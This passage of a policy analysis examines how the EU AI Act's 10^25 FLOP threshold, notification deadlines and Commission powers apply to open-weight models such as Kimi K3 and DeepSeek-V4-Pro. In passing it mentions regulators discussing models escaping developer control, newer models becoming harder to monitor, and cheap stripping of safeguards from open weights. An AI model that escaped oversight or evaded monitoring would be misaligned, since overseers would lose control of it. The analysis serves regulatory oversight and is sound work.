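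The training compute of other models has to be partly guessed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active parameters of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 104 billion, but the number of training tokens is uncertain. Training K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it used as many tokens as K2, and 2.1 × 10^25 if it used as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the open-weight models in the benchmark paper *J-tau* (2026), has 17 billion active parameters, as its name indicates, and would need 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The best figure for Meta comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

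| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* | Too close to call |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | About 1 to 2 × 10^25 | Parameters in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, tokens assumed | Probably |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens in *Kimi K2* | No |
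| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba, 2026) | Below 10^25 unless it trained on 98 trillion tokens | Model name in *J-tau* | Probably not |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, still in training in mid-2025) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Preliminary estimate by Epoch AI | Yes, if Meta finished and published it |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, 2026), gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025), Mistral Large 3 (2025) | No reliable figure | Missing from Epoch AI's list, which dates from mid-2025 | Unclear |

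The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pre-training. DeepSeek then trained the model further, and another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take it over the threshold, so it may well belong in the class. Total parameter count is a poor guide in such cases. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on Chinese models in the EU, equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twenty times as many and is still borderline.

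When a developer discloses neither a model's active parameters nor the size of its training data, Epoch AI infers the training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch found that these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such thresholds rely on figures the developers report themselves. Before a release, the AI Office has even less to check those figures against. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot had not disclosed K3's active parameters or its training data at launch, so outsiders could not use them to make even a rough calculation of its training compute.

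Models below the notification threshold can still be capable. DeepSeek estimates in its report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. A developer could publish the weights of a model like that without having had to notify the Commission.

### What 10^25 FLOP buys over time

Developers keep getting more capability out of the same computation through better architectures, cleaner data and improved training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* uses an older figure of threefold. The table shows how much computation a developer would have needed in the starting year to match a model trained later with 10^25 FLOP.

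| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

If the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls sixfold each year, one that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, which is less than 3% of the threshold.

The training compute of the leading open model has already fallen from well above the threshold to well below it, even as the leading model improved. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best open pre-trained model with about a tenth of that.

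The sixfold rate is an average and may not hold for every company. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot measured a gain of about 2.5 times between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. That figure probably understates the whole improvement, since it covers pre-training but not the reinforcement learning that followed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. So some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer with the same know-how could match them with under 10^25 FLOP in about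 15 months, by early 2028. If it grows threefold, that would take about 25 months. A lab without Anthropic's methods would take longer. Compute still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Developers of open models have good reason to economise on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet open-weight models have been only about four months behind closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the gap for K3 at four to five months.

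### How distillation lowers the count

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up abilities that took the teacher far more computation to acquire. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider need not count the computation used to train the teacher. The provider must count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, but this is usually small. For example, generating a trillion tokens with a teacher that has 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the threshold.

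Each of the two largest Chinese open models was distilled from teacher models that its own developer trained. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Moonshot did the same with nine teachers for K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. On a literal reading of the guidelines, neither company has to count the extra training that specialized the teachers. They must still count the pre-training of any weights that the final model starts from.

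A lab could use this to keep an open-weight model out of the class by training a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keeping it private, and publishing a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could answer that the teacher and student belong to the same model's lifecycle, so the student stays in the teacher's class. But it would be odd to exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total if the student were in the class anyway, so a developer could reasonably rely on the exclusion.

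A developer that trains on answers from a rival's hosted model, a form of distillation, will find it almost impossible to calculate the total computation behind its own model, because it doesn't know how large the rival's model is or how much computation went into the answers. In an openly political report from November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. scaling01 agrees that distillation accounts for some of the progress but says that nobody knows how much, and adds that catching up may be easier than leading.

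### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them, so a model trained with less can also qualify. But according to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, until the Commission adopts further indicators, only the compute threshold or a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the class triggers notification. A lab that matched the most capable models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would arguably have to manage its model's risks but would not have to notify the Commission.

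The Commission can fill this gap by designating models under Article 51(1)(b), which lets it place a model in the class if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of high-impact models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the numbers of business and other users. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that only one of the criteria concerns compute. It also argues that a model must pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, in addition to having high-impact capabilities.

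*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model, even though it took only 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. This is partly because Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output, which is a good reason to think the legislators had biological risks in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines such a model should normally be able to generate language, images or video. A biological model would have to qualify as an exception before the Commission could apply Annex XIII.

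The criteria are much harder to apply before release. Only the developer knows the size of the model and its data, so the Commission would have to ask, and it is unclear whether a first-time developer must answer. Benchmark results require a finished model and access to it. The number of users doesn't help, because an unpublished model has no users.

Article 51 allows designation of a model that "has" the relevant capabilities, whereas the notification rule in Article 52 also covers a model that will meet the condition later. Designating a half-trained model based on a forecast would therefore be open to challenge.

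A developer of open weights could also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, since that standard rises as the technology improves. A model four months behind the frontier may not meet the standard and still be dangerous. The House committee cites an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The danger depends on what defenders have had time to fix, which the law's comparison between models does not measure. The Commission's best answer is that Article 51(1)(b) also covers a model with an equivalent "impact", though the Commission would have to explain how an unreleased model can have an impact.

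If the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it, so the provider cannot have breached them earlier. If a provider's model crossed the compute threshold and the provider failed to notify the Commission, however, its duties date from the moment the model met that condition. A provider that disagrees with a designation under Annex XIII must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must then give new reasons, so a designation made before the weights are published would be hard to reverse quickly.

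### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. The Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk in response to an alert, but the alert itself doesn't classify the model.

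The panel's members have little more information about an unreleased model than other outsiders do. They can study the developer's previous models, read its papers and ask the Commission to request information. This could support a well-founded suspicion about a company that releases models steadily, but it would give them almost no basis for one about an unknown laboratory with nothing on the market.

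The regulator's realistic chance to notice a model in time is a hosted preview, in which the developer offers the model through its own services before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced such a preview on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. They came out on 26 July, so outsiders had ten days to test the model before anyone could download it. scaling01 was able to compare K3 with its American rivals after one day of benchmarking. But none of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, so an expert who wanted to alert the AI Office would have had to run those tests independently. Developers also do not have to offer a preview, and one that wanted to avoid attention could publish the weights on the first day.

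### Altered copies of published weights

Once weights are public, other people produce new versions, some of which could be more dangerous than the original. The one-third rule determines which of those people count as providers. A third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2.

Dangerous changes can cost far less. The House committee says someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computation. According to Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a few thousand dollars would buy roughly a few times 10^21 FLOP. An attacker could spend several hundred times that sum modifying DeepSeek-V4-Pro before becoming a provider under the Act.

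The rule could also let a model cross the threshold without anyone having a duty to report it. Suppose a firm adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the estimate above, the total is then 1.02 × 10^25, because the guidelines count the computation behind weights that a developer builds on. But the firm added only about 5%, well under one-third, so it is not a provider, and DeepSeek has no duty to report a change it did not make. The one-third figure is only indicative, however, and the Commission could argue that the change was significant for another reason, such as a large increase in systemic risk.

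If a modifier cannot know or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10^25 FLOP for originals in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Someone modifying a model outside that class can therefore become a provider after only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the resulting duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. The modifier has to notify the regulator only if the original was in the systemic-risk class or the modifier's own total passes 10^25 FLOP.

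### Whether the Commission will change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for doing this automatically. In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a statement that the threshold should change over time because many models were probably above it and DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

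Some of the pressure is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to move it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, because the class was meant for a few leading models and many now exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had found 33 by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi reported that tens more were due within months. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, though the number may be lower, since Kaplan has remarked that outsiders usually overestimate training compute.

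A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably remove the regulator's chance to intervene early on open-weight models, because none of the models with an estimate in the table comes near it. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold instead, since models can reach the same capability with less compute. At the sixfold rate, the threshold would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year to keep catching the same capability, and it would then cover Kimi K2 along with a great many harmless models.

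There is still a good case for a simple compute threshold. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a provider can estimate it fairly easily. It is also one of the few relevant facts a provider knows before training starts, when nobody can test the model. And it leaves less room for dispute than a benchmark score, which experts may argue about for months.

The Commission should probably keep a compute threshold for early warning and add a second trigger based on capability. It could do this through a delegated act, for instance by requiring notification when a model passes a set score on tests of cyberattack skills. This notice would come only after training, but it would cover efficient and distilled models that never reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would also have to specify when developers must run the tests, or a developer could upload the weights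 first and test them afterwards.

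## Whether there is time to act between notification and publication

A developer can publish its weights without waiting for the Commission to reply to its notification. Notification therefore helps only if it leaves the Commission enough time before publication to find out whether the model is dangerous and, if so, to issue an order. The time available depends at least as much on the developer's hardware as on the law.

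### A calendar for an imaginary model

Suppose a company plans to train an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. It will upload the weights as soon as the model is finished, without offering a hosted version first. Assume that the company's duties begin when training starts, as the Commission believes, and that it answers every request on time.

Pre-training time is the total computation divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. The run takes about 90 days on 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and about 6 days on 100,000 chips at 10^15. Real runs take somewhat longer because hardware fails and engineers have to restart the training.

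After pre-training, the company has to make the model usable through further training (post-training) and run its own safety tests. The calendar assumes that post-training takes 60 days and adds little to the computation. The last column shows a company that hurries and takes two weeks.

| | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips, short post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
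| Training passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 18 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Pre-training ends | Day 90 | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Last day to notify the Commission | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Company uploads the weights | Day 150 | Day 66 | Day 20 |
| Time from notification to upload | 136 days | 52 days | 6 days |

If the company first learns on day 0 that its model will cross the threshold, it can finish pre-training on the larger cluster more than a week before it has to notify the Commission.

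The next table shows the regulator working at a routine pace and at an urgent one. At the routine pace, the regulator takes the steps one at a time and gives the company the usual ten working days to comment before an interim order. At the urgent pace, it sets short deadlines and hears the company only after the order. All the durations are assumptions, since the law fixes almost none of them.

| Step | Routine pace | Urgent pace |
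|---|---|---|
| Notification arrives | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Commission sends a request for information | Day 21 | Day 16 |
| Company answers | Day 42 | Day 23 |
| Testers get access to the model | Day 84 | Day 30 |
| Tests end | Day 112 | Day 44 |
| Commission orders interim measures | Day 126 | Day 47 |

If the company uses 16,000 chips, even the routine regulator finishes 24 days before the upload. If it uses 100,000, the routine regulator gets access to the model 18 days after the weights are published. The urgent regulator would still have 19 days to spare, unless the company cuts post-training to two weeks. In that case, the weights are public three days before the company's answers are due.

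Working at the urgent pace helps the Commission less than the table suggests when the model is trained on the smaller cluster. On day 30, only a third of pre-training is done, and the Commission would learn little about what the final model can do by testing the unfinished one. Useful testing could start around day 90, so with two weeks of tests and three days to prepare an order, the order would be ready around day 107. A slow training run gives the regulator time for the paperwork, but the regulator can only test the model properly during post-training, or later if the company offers a hosted preview.

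The Commission can save time by evaluating a model with systemic risk without first waiting for answers to a request for information. That would bring the routine regulator's access forward from day 84 to day 63, but the tests would still end on day 91, well after the larger cluster's model is public. The Commission could also order interim measures without testing the model if the company has failed to answer a request and there is other evidence of serious danger. At the urgent pace, the earliest such order would come on about day 26, still too late for the company with the short post-training.

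A hosted preview would help more. If the company with the short post-training offered one for ten days, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, it would upload the weights on day 30, just as the regulator acting urgently got access to the model. But outside experts could have been testing the hosted version since day 20, and the Commission could have used their results.

The regulator would also have more time if the company notified the Commission 30 days before training instead of 14 days after training started. The regulator could then have its answers and have arranged its access by the time pre-training ended on day 6. Two weeks of tests would end on day 20, the same day as the quickest upload. Article 52 arguably requires this earlier notice if the company already knows that the model will cross the threshold, but in practice only the company can say when it knew.

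The 6-day run is an extreme case. A company with 100,000 such chips could train a model with almost 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so it would have little reason to stop at 5 × 10^25 FLOP for its best model. But it might train a smaller model for publication and keep the larger one on its own servers.

Most developers of open weights have far less hardware, so the 90-day run looks more realistic for them. But their models also tend to need less computation. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, would take about 20 days on the 16,000 chips. With 60 days of post-training, it would be public on day 80, four days before a regulator following the routine process would get access. Efficiency gains that keep many open-weight models below the threshold also leave less time to examine those just above it.

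### Five months to get access to Mythos

The assumption that access can be arranged in six weeks may be optimistic, judging by the Commission's experience with Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that this model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, and limited its use to selected organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, EU officials discussed the model with the company on 15 April and planned further meetings.

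Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there had been "four or five meetings" by May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported, but the EU still had no access to the model. The Commission could not yet compel Anthropic to provide it. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

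IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do so. Anthropic had also declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice and were dealing with the same officials, so the speed of access depended mostly on how willing each company was to give it.

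The US government may also have had a say in whether the EU got access to Mythos. In late May, as Commission officials prepared to visit Anthropic in San Francisco, the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cited a person familiar with the plans who thought access would probably need Washington's approval. Soon afterwards, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that test Mythos before wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

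Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said that the two sides still had to agree on terms and set up a framework for "secure access" on the European side before ENISA could use the model. According to Techzine, a technology news site, US restrictions then kept Mythos 5, a newer version, from users abroad until 30 June, and even after that only approved American organisations could use it at first.

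On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes this as the end of a process that began in spring. The confirmation came 148 days after the April meeting and about 100 days after Anthropic's offer. If the imaginary company with 16,000 chips had started training on the day of that meeting, it would have published its weights two days after the confirmation.

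The Mythos episode is imperfect evidence of how long a formal evaluation would take. For most of the period, the Commission had no power to demand access, and a developer about to publish its weights has less reason to guard them than Anthropic had. Even after August, access seems to have come by agreement. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that access followed discussions with the Commission and does not mention a formal decision. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, and it was interested in the model for cybersecurity rather than compliance with the Act.

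Some of the delay could still recur in a formal case, because testers who receive unpublished weights need somewhere safe to run them. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are developing a secure testing platform with the EU's Joint Research Centre, and that the platform is due by the end of 2026. If it works, the Commission will not have to negotiate the practical arrangements from scratch each time.

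By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had not given to the agency. A regulator examining a planned open release could have the same problem if the company keeps training the model during testing. To assess the model people will download, testers need the final version or something very close to it.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information.

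The Commission's questions varied by company. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the models' use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

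Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was not so simple, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The published accounts of these questions do not mention plans to publish weights, and the question about monitoring is of little use for downloaded copies. The Commission may have asked about release plans in the confidential parts of the requests, but a company could apparently answer everything Virkkunen described without revealing that it planned to upload a model the following week.

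At first, the Commission did not name any recipients. Virkkunen said it had not sent requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies matter most for open weights, since most of the leading open models come from China. But their names are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.

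OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their requests later than the first group. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that dates these requests to October. On 9 October, Virkkunen discussed the requests at the scientific panel's special meeting on models that escape their developers' control. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

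*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The deadlines for answering these requests are not public. In early December, more than 100 days after the first requests of 24 August, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the two companies' replies.

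The Commission might act faster in an emergency. It was looking into past incidents rather than a planned upload, so it had little reason to set a deadline of a few days. But it has not yet shown that it can act within days.

A company could cause further delay by ignoring a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission can then send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so the Commission could skip it. Sending one would add at least another week to the urgent calendar.

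### What the Commission has not yet used

As of 6 December 2026, there were no public reports that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered interim measures, or taken any action against an open-weight release. The Commission could have used confidential talks to persuade a developer to delay a release, but there is no public evidence of that.

The Commission has been able to act for only four months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 26 July, a week before the Commission could demand any information. Its inaction on K3 is therefore not evidence of how it would use its present powers.

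The Commission has been more forceful in public. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said on 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was talking about companies whose main models run on their own servers, where a withdrawal could be effective. He did not say whether the Commission would use these powers before a model's first release.

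In October, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also warned that competition could lead companies to release models they had not tested enough. She was appealing to companies' judgement, however, and did not announce that the Commission would prevent such releases.

The Commission could open its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December or January, according to Stanciuc. The cases would show how the Commission interprets the exemption for research, but once it opened a case, it could not issue an emergency order in that case under the procedural regulation.

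### How many people can do the work

Published staff figures for the AI Office seem to conflict, partly because they count different things. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

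A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. This may be the same unit counted on a different date or without some of its support staff, which would explain the small difference, but neither source confirms this.

The third figure comes from *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), which reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they all came on top of the June total, the office would grow to around 180. If they all joined the safety unit, that unit would nearly double to about 80. But 38 is so close to the other two figures that some of these people may already have been counted.

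Even the higher estimate is small for the task. A safety unit of about 40 has roughly one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by mid-2025, and its staff also have to read reports, write requests and follow up on incidents. They do not need to evaluate every model, and outside experts can help with testing, but an urgent evaluation would still take several specialists away from other work for weeks. Two urgent releases in the same month could be more than the unit can handle.

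### What cases under the Digital Services Act suggest

The Commission's record with online platforms gives some idea of how fast it can move. It opened proceedings against X, the social network, in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros in December 2025. The fine settled only some of the alleged breaches, so the case was still unfinished after almost two years. Every upload in the imaginary calendar would come long before the end of such a case.

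The Commission can also act within days, as the TikTok Lite case shows. In April 2024, TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos. On 17 April, the Commission gave the company 24 hours to provide its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme through interim measures. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. It also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August.

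That is faster than the urgent calendar, where the company takes a week just to answer a request. The Commission relied on a missing risk assessment and a credible threat of an order, without testing anything, and one week was enough. A similar approach could work against a planned upload if the developer of a model with systemic risk could not show that it had assessed the risks.

There are three reasons for caution about the comparison. First, the Digital Services Act expressly allows interim measures, whereas the Commission's power to order them for AI models is open to challenge. Second, TikTok had a large EU business to protect, while a small developer outside the EU that gives its weights away may have very little. Third, TikTok could switch its programme off for everyone even after launch, but a developer that responded a week after uploading its weights could not switch off copies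 that people had already downloaded.

### Talks or formal powers

The European Commission still prefers to begin with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues, which it describes as its "first tool of choice". It said before August that it would, if anything, intensify them once its powers took effect. It presents them as a way to assess compliance and help companies improve. There is a reasonable case that they are faster than formal powers, though the Commission does not claim this.

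An official can call a company the day its notification arrives, without drafting a formal request that states a legal basis and the possible fines. If the company says it plans to publish in June, the official can ask it to wait for a particular test, and the company can agree immediately. OpenAI's voluntary offer of access shows that companies sometimes cooperate before anyone can force them. Talks are also less likely than a formal request to end in court.

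But talks are fast only if the company wants to cooperate, and even then it may describe its model too favourably. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, point out in an open letter to the European Council that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including computation figures and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests by using its other powers, "from evaluations to market removal and fines".

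The AI Office had to send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. This gives the critics some support, because if a model's weights had been due for publication, the office might have discovered the problem only after they were out.

The critics' proposal would not solve the timing problem by itself, though. The Commission would still move from requests to evaluations and only then to removal, at much the same pace as the routine calendar. Removal comes too late for open weights, so the Commission would have to be ready to skip steps.

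The Commission can also combine talks with formal powers. It could call the developer on the day the notification arrives, ask whether and when it will publish the weights, and have a formal request ready to send if it gets no clear answer within two or three days. If the developer promises to wait, the Commission can try to make that promise binding. This would put very little burden on a cooperative company, and the Commission would learn early which companies need an urgent evaluation. It would not help with a company that finishes training in six days, notifies the Commission on the last permitted day and uploads the weights that evening.

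## Whether an EU order can stop weights published abroad

Even a timely Commission order may fail to keep the weights private. The Act governs the EU market, but anyone with an internet connection can download weights from a public page. If a developer in Hangzhou or California obeys the order by publishing everywhere except the EU, copies will soon reach Europe anyway. An attacker outside the EU could also use the model against a European hospital without any copy entering the bloc.

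### What an order would forbid

According to the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers who place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. The Act therefore doesn't bind a foreign developer merely because its model is dangerous.

Both of the Commission's possible powers to hold a model back refer to the market. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's procedural regulation mentions preventing a model "from being made available on the market", and Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market". In the Act, "the market" means the EU market. On the plain wording, the Commission can order a developer not to offer a model in the EU, but neither text mentions publication elsewhere.

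The Act's rules for AI systems reach further than its rules for models. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The provision does not mention models, which suggests that the legislators considered effects from abroad and extended the law to them only for systems.

The Commission could still try to order a worldwide halt. The list of interim measures in Article 5(3) is open-ended, and an order limited to the EU would do little against a file that anyone can copy. The Court of Justice has not ruled out worldwide orders in other fields. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), it held that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide but did not forbid authorities from ordering it to do so. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering the worldwide removal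 of a defamatory post, within the limits of international law.

Those cases protected identifiable people, and national courts and authorities had the powers in question. A Commission order against publishing weights in the United States or China would rest on a power whose existence is disputed, and would forbid something that may be lawful there. The texts support an order limited to the EU much better than a worldwide one.

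An order limited to the EU could still stop publication everywhere, because uploading the weights to a repository that people in the EU can use would breach it. The developer would have to wait or find a way to exclude the EU.

It is unclear how thorough the exclusion must be. Under the Commission's Blue Guide on product law, the test is generally whether an online seller targets customers in the EU, and a website does not target them merely because they can open it. This works tolerably for goods, since a seller decides where to ship, but is harder to apply to a free file. A developer that publishes only on a Chinese-language site could argue that it isn't supplying the EU, but the argument would be much weaker for an English page on Hugging Face.

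### Developers that leave the EU out

Paragraphs 58 and 59 of the European Commission's guidelines cover models that reach the EU indirectly. If an American lab releases a model outside the EU, and a Canadian company builds a medical assistant on it and sells the assistant to clinics in Spain, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too. Its aim is to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply with the Act.

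The American lab is normally the provider, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of the model in products intended for the EU. In that case, the Canadian company becomes the provider. It would need to document a model it didn't train and, if the model is in the systemic-risk class, assess and reduce its risks.

This gives companies a strong reason not to build European products on an excluded model. But the duties pass to the Canadian company only when it sells something in the EU, which may be long after the lab published the weights. The Commission could then keep the assistant out of Spanish clinics but could not undo the weights' publication.

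| How the developer publishes the weights | Provider under the guidelines | What an EU-only order could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone, including the EU | The developer | Stop the upload, unless the developer decides to exclude the EU |
| EU users excluded, but products sold in the EU allowed | The developer, once a product containing the model reaches the EU | Probably nothing about publication abroad |
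| EU clearly excluded, including products | Whoever sells a product containing the model in the EU | Nothing about publication abroad |

The guidelines don't cover a developer that notifies the Commission, learns that an order is coming and then rewrites its licence to exclude the EU. The developer could argue that it will never be the model's provider. The Commission might still pursue an earlier breach, such as an unanswered request for information, but this would not prevent publication abroad.

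A licence that shuts out Europeans would not qualify as open source under the Act, because the Commission accepts user checks on an open-source model only if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. That matters little to a developer outside the Act, who doesn't need its open-source exemption, but it may put off programmers who want to share their work across borders.

### Meta's licence for Llama

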